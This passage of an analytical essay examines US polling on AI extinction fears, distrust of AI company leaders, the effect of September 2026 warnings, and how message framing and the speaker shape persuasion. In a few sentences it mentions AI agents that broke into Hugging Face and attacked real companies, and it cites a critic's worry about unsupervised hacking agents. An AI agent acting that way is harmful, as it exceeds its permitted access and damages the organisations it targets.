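Marks's remark that senior employees worry most has the same difficulty. They may worry because they see more, or because Anthropic's founders already feared AI and hired and promoted people who agreed with them.

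The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them, and he finds that alarming. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he suggests that Altman, Amodei and many of their staff follow an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He does not think that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own, but he expects unsupervised agents with hacking tools to do great harm. In his view, the companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue, so only ideology explains why they don't. He probably underestimates how much businesses will pay for an agent that works for days without help. But if he is even partly right, sincere belief makes the companies more dangerous, because fines are less likely to deter people on a mission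 than people who only want profit.

A sincere speaker can still stand to gain from being believed. A surgeon who recommends an operation may believe in it completely and also earn more by performing it, so a careful patient asks another surgeon who won't be doing the operation.

Believing a warning also doesn't make it true. In 1844 thousands of Americans believed the preacher William Miller's prediction that Christ would return that October. Some left their crops to rot in the fields, which was strong evidence that they believed it, but the prediction was wrong. Likewise, a salesman who cares nothing about fire may be right that a house needs a smoke alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against people who study the motives of AI executives, writing that if discussing the danger is profitable, "that doesn't affect whether the danger is real". Judging Hubinger's 10% requires examining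 how AI systems behave and whether anyone can control them, and it would require the same if he had never worked for Anthropic.

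## How does the public respond to each message?

Most Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, and most distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned about the threat that future AI systems could pose to human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. The poll was published on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. It sampled 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

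If 73% of American adults share the leaders' worry and 74% have little or no trust in them, at least 47% must be in both groups, because the two groups add up to 147% of adults.

Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the requirement. This is a poor result for the part of the message in which a company presents itself as the right one to build the technology.

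### A danger or a stunt?

Politico asked more directly about the leaders' motives in a September poll of over 2,000 adults. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would end humanity, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. That figure includes 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought the end "almost certain". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) rounds the total up to two thirds and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

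Only 26% thought AI leaders were giving the warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that sceptics are a loud minority and that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". But he doesn't give the other possible answers, which affect how to interpret the figure. If the only choices were a stunt and sincere concern, people who saw some of both had to pick one. The 26% would also exclude anyone who was unsure.

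Still, the figure is far below the 74% who told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the same leaders. If both polls are about right, at least 48% of adults distrust the leaders but don't call their warnings a stunt, so they must have some other reason for their distrust.

An earlier poll suggests a possible reason. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI, and people could say yes or no to each of four aims. Seventy-eight percent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. Seventy-one percent said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they were trying to make tasks easier. Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% thought the companies wanted both more power for themselves and scientific and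 medical advances. The poll had a margin of error of 2.7 points.

Critics and defenders of the companies tend to argue about whether the leaders are sincere. Much of the public seems to have a different complaint, that the leaders may mean what they say but are acting in their own interest.

### How far the wording matters

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how a pollster asks. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is less than half of Politico's 63%. The September warnings came between the two polls, but a "moderate risk" is also a much lower bar than "likely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could call that a moderate risk without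 thinking extinction likely.

It is even easier to say yes to a question about concern. One comment on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you" can mean either how worried someone is, given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Nearly everyone would be concerned in the second sense. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore not a measure of how many Americans expect AI to threaten their survival, or even of how many think it has a sizeable chance of doing so.

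Polls about slowing AI down have the same problem. Politico found that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Some people who would otherwise have supported a pause probably chose the milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

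Amodei had asked for roughly the same thing six days earlier. The public agrees with his proposal much more than it trusts leaders of AI companies.

Worrying about extinction is also different from acting on it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. According to Jain's headline, they don't care, which seems harsh. A voter who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first whatever the odds of extinction, and another may see nothing useful to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), compared the danger to the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

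### Did the September warnings change anyone's mind?

A single poll can't show whether the warnings had any effect, because many people were already worried before September. Quinnipiac's 73% has no comparable earlier figure. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 80% were concerned about AI, but that question was about AI in general.

Pollsters did repeat a few questions, or asked very similar ones.

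| Question | Earlier results | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February 2026 | 64% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

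Quinnipiac's question about harm and good gives the clearest comparison because the pollster used the same wording each time. Between March and September, the share expecting more harm than good fell by two points, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points and the September sample was slightly smaller, so a two-point change could easily be chance. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in the year before March.

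This might mean the warnings had little effect, or it might reflect Quinnipiac's question, which asked about people's day-to-day lives. Someone newly afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work next week. The question would pick up anger about electricity bills or homework better than fear of a superintelligence.

The second row of the table is less exact. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% of respondents answered "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which almost everybody chose one of the three speeds. AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If Pew had made its undecided respondents choose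 a speed, its February figure might well have been higher than AP-NORC's in September. In early May, 71% had already told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. These results don't suggest that the public changed its mind in September.

YouGov has the longest record on extinction itself, having asked several times how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement at the end of May. YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults on 20 November, and YouGov (2024) reported 39% in a later poll.

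So the industry's most famous warning produced no lasting change in answers to the poll question best suited to detecting one. Concern may have jumped for a few weeks that June and then faded, which polls in April and November would have missed. Concern began to rise again after March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), well over a year before Coxon resigned.

Since 2023, the growth in concern about AI ending humanity has been among liberals. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned then, but now 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The warnings may have had little to do with this change, since other events in those three years could explain it, including Trump's return to office and his support for the industry.

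Polls on the pace of AI show signs of a similar split. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in AP-NORC's September poll. Different pollsters and wordings could explain some of the change, but Republicans may also have taken their cue from Trump, who between the two polls called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and rejected a slowdown. If so, the September warnings could have frightened some people and put off others, with little change in the average.

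The parties are closer on some other questions. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties.

### What people make of the promise

The public is less receptive to the promise of benefits than to the warning. In June 2026, before Coxon's resignation, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 9% were more excited than concerned, while 52% were more concerned than excited. A year earlier, the figures were 10% and 50%.

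Another 37% felt equally concerned and excited, about four times the share who were mainly excited. They come closest to the outlook that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis express in public.

People discriminate between promises, too. Quinnipiac asked in March about several areas of life.

| Area | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 43% | 45% |
| Day-to-day life | 34% | 55% |
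| Education | 27% | 64% |

Health care is the benefit developers mention most, and it is also where the public is closest to being persuaded. In the September CBS poll, Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances. But support has limits even in medicine. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 3% said they would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both.

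Few surveys ask people to weigh the benefits of AI against the case for not building it at all. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came close by asking whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. About two thirds agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", which shows that people can expect great benefits from AI and still have moral doubts about creating it. In Politico's poll, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits.

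In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that presenting AI as immensely powerful and dangerous works for fundraising but makes "a scary pitch to consumers". It cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26% viewed AI positively. The warnings of catastrophe can't fully explain that result, because Altman and others had also been predicting job losses, which can frighten people who don't believe in superintelligence. In September, Axios reported that the laboratories were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and unsure how to show off its benefits.

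### Believing the warning and using the product

AI use has grown, and so has anger about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August. It found that 68% used AI personally, up from 45% in late 2024, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over the same period. Half of all adults were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users.

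Combining this with Quinnipiac's figures gives a rough minimum for the share of adults who fear for human survival, distrust the companies' leaders and use AI, the group that is hardest to understand. If at least 47% of adults have both the fear and the distrust, and 68% use AI, at least 15% do all three. The true figure is probably much higher, since daily users worry about as much as everyone else.

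It is reasonable to believe a company's warning while distrusting the company. If a neighbour warns you that his dog bites, you will probably believe him and think less of him for letting it off the lead. You don't need to trust his character, because few people invent faults in their own dogs. Distrust can even make the warning more alarming, since someone who thinks AI companies are greedy and careless has more reason to fear what they are building than someone who trusts them.

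People also have sources other than the companies. They can hear the same warning from independent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, or read about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they can believe Hubinger's warning about extinction without relying on Anthropic's word.

Using the product is another decision. A person who gives up ChatGPT loses its help immediately and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, because the companies will continue without that one customer. Many people who worry about climate change still fly for much the same reason. The same person might vote for a law that slowed every company, and in Quinnipiac's September poll most respondents supported something similar.

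People also use AI without much trust in the product itself. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, but she is deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that the president opposes regulation.

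People with more experience of AI may even fear it more. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. General anxiety doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Using the tools may have convinced people that AI was powerful, but it is at least as likely that people who followed AI closely were quicker to try the tools and had also heard more of the warnings.

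Rising use suggests that fear has not driven many customers away. It doesn't mean that fear attracts them, since, given these figures, people may be using AI in spite of their fear.

### Testing one message against another

Polls can't show which message changes opinion, because pollsters don't control what people have heard. The Seismic Foundation tested messages on 1,063 respondents in 2025. Messages about existential risk did worst, and messages about jobs and children did best.

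The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, and that the foundation's research also found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns. The foundation wants people to care about the dangers of AI, so it has an interest in finding messages that work, but that interest doesn't obviously bias the result. Donors to the AI safety movement had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and they would presumably have preferred to learn that the public found the subject compelling.

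The result is also plausible. Theusch told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and Stewart's was children. They are only two people, but they named the two subjects that did best in the test, and both affect people they can picture. People can accept a message without being moved by it. Voters in The Argument's poll called extinction likely but ranked other issues above it.

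The test was run before September 2026, so it doesn't measure how people respond to the same words now that agents have attacked real companies and Anthropic's own researchers have warned of extinction. A message about existential risk that sounded like science fiction in 2025 might do better today. Repeating the test with the same wording would quickly settle whether it does.

A second result points the other way. At an event at Harvard in 2026, the audience's median estimate of AI risk rose from 50% to 70%. That is a very large shift by the standards of persuasion research, but the audience chose to attend and, with a starting median of 50%, was far from representative of the public. There was also no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending time among worried people or knowing which answer they expect.

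The two results are compatible. A long discussion may strongly influence an audience that is already interested, while a short message about extinction has little effect on most other people. If so, the warning would work best on the people who least need persuading. It might still matter a great deal to the companies, because interested audiences include future employees, officials and donors.

### Who gives the warning

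Neither test measures how the speaker affects the response, but the public trusts some speakers on AI more than others. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and found that university researchers and the US military were the most trusted developers of AI, with Facebook near the bottom. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that people preferred scientific bodies and regulators to make the decisions about AI, with technology companies in fourth place. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, but Gallup found similarly low trust in 2026, when 27% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

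A warning from a professor may not persuade more people than the same warning from a chief executive, judging by research on climate change. In a 2018 experiment, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave people corrections of misinformation about the scientific consensus and varied the supposed speaker. Corrections attributed to Republicans worked best, apparently because Republicans who accepted the consensus were speaking against their party's interest.

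An AI executive who warns of extinction might have the same advantage, but only with listeners who think he loses something by giving the warning. The quarter of Americans who call the warnings a marketing stunt think he benefits. The same words should carry more weight with them coming from Hinton, a professor, because the charge of fear-based marketing should not weaken his warning.

No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI catastrophe, or to have tested the warning and the promise together. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, no group read headlines about both existential risk and benefits. So it remains unclear whether adding a promise to a warning makes the speaker look balanced or makes the warning look like part of a sales pitch.

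The missing comparison would vary both the speaker and the message, which requires at least four groups. One group reads a warning from the head of an AI company, and another reads the same warning with a promise of cures and prosperity added. The other two groups read the same texts attributed to a university scientist. Everyone then rates the danger, the likely benefits and the speaker's honesty, and says whether they would use the product and whether they want it regulated.

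The interesting question is whether the promise raises or lowers trust in the executive more than trust in the scientist. Answering it requires a large sample because researchers must compare two differences. If about half of respondents trust the speaker, and the promise changes that share by five percentage points more for the executive than for the scientist, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The four groups would total about 12,500 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies.

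If the promise lowered trust in the executive but not in the scientist, the audience would be reacting to the executive's commercial interest, and Amodei would do better to leave the cures out of his warnings. If it lowered trust in both, people would find the combination hard to accept from anyone. If it raised trust in both, the companies would have good reason to keep giving the two messages together, even if critics object.
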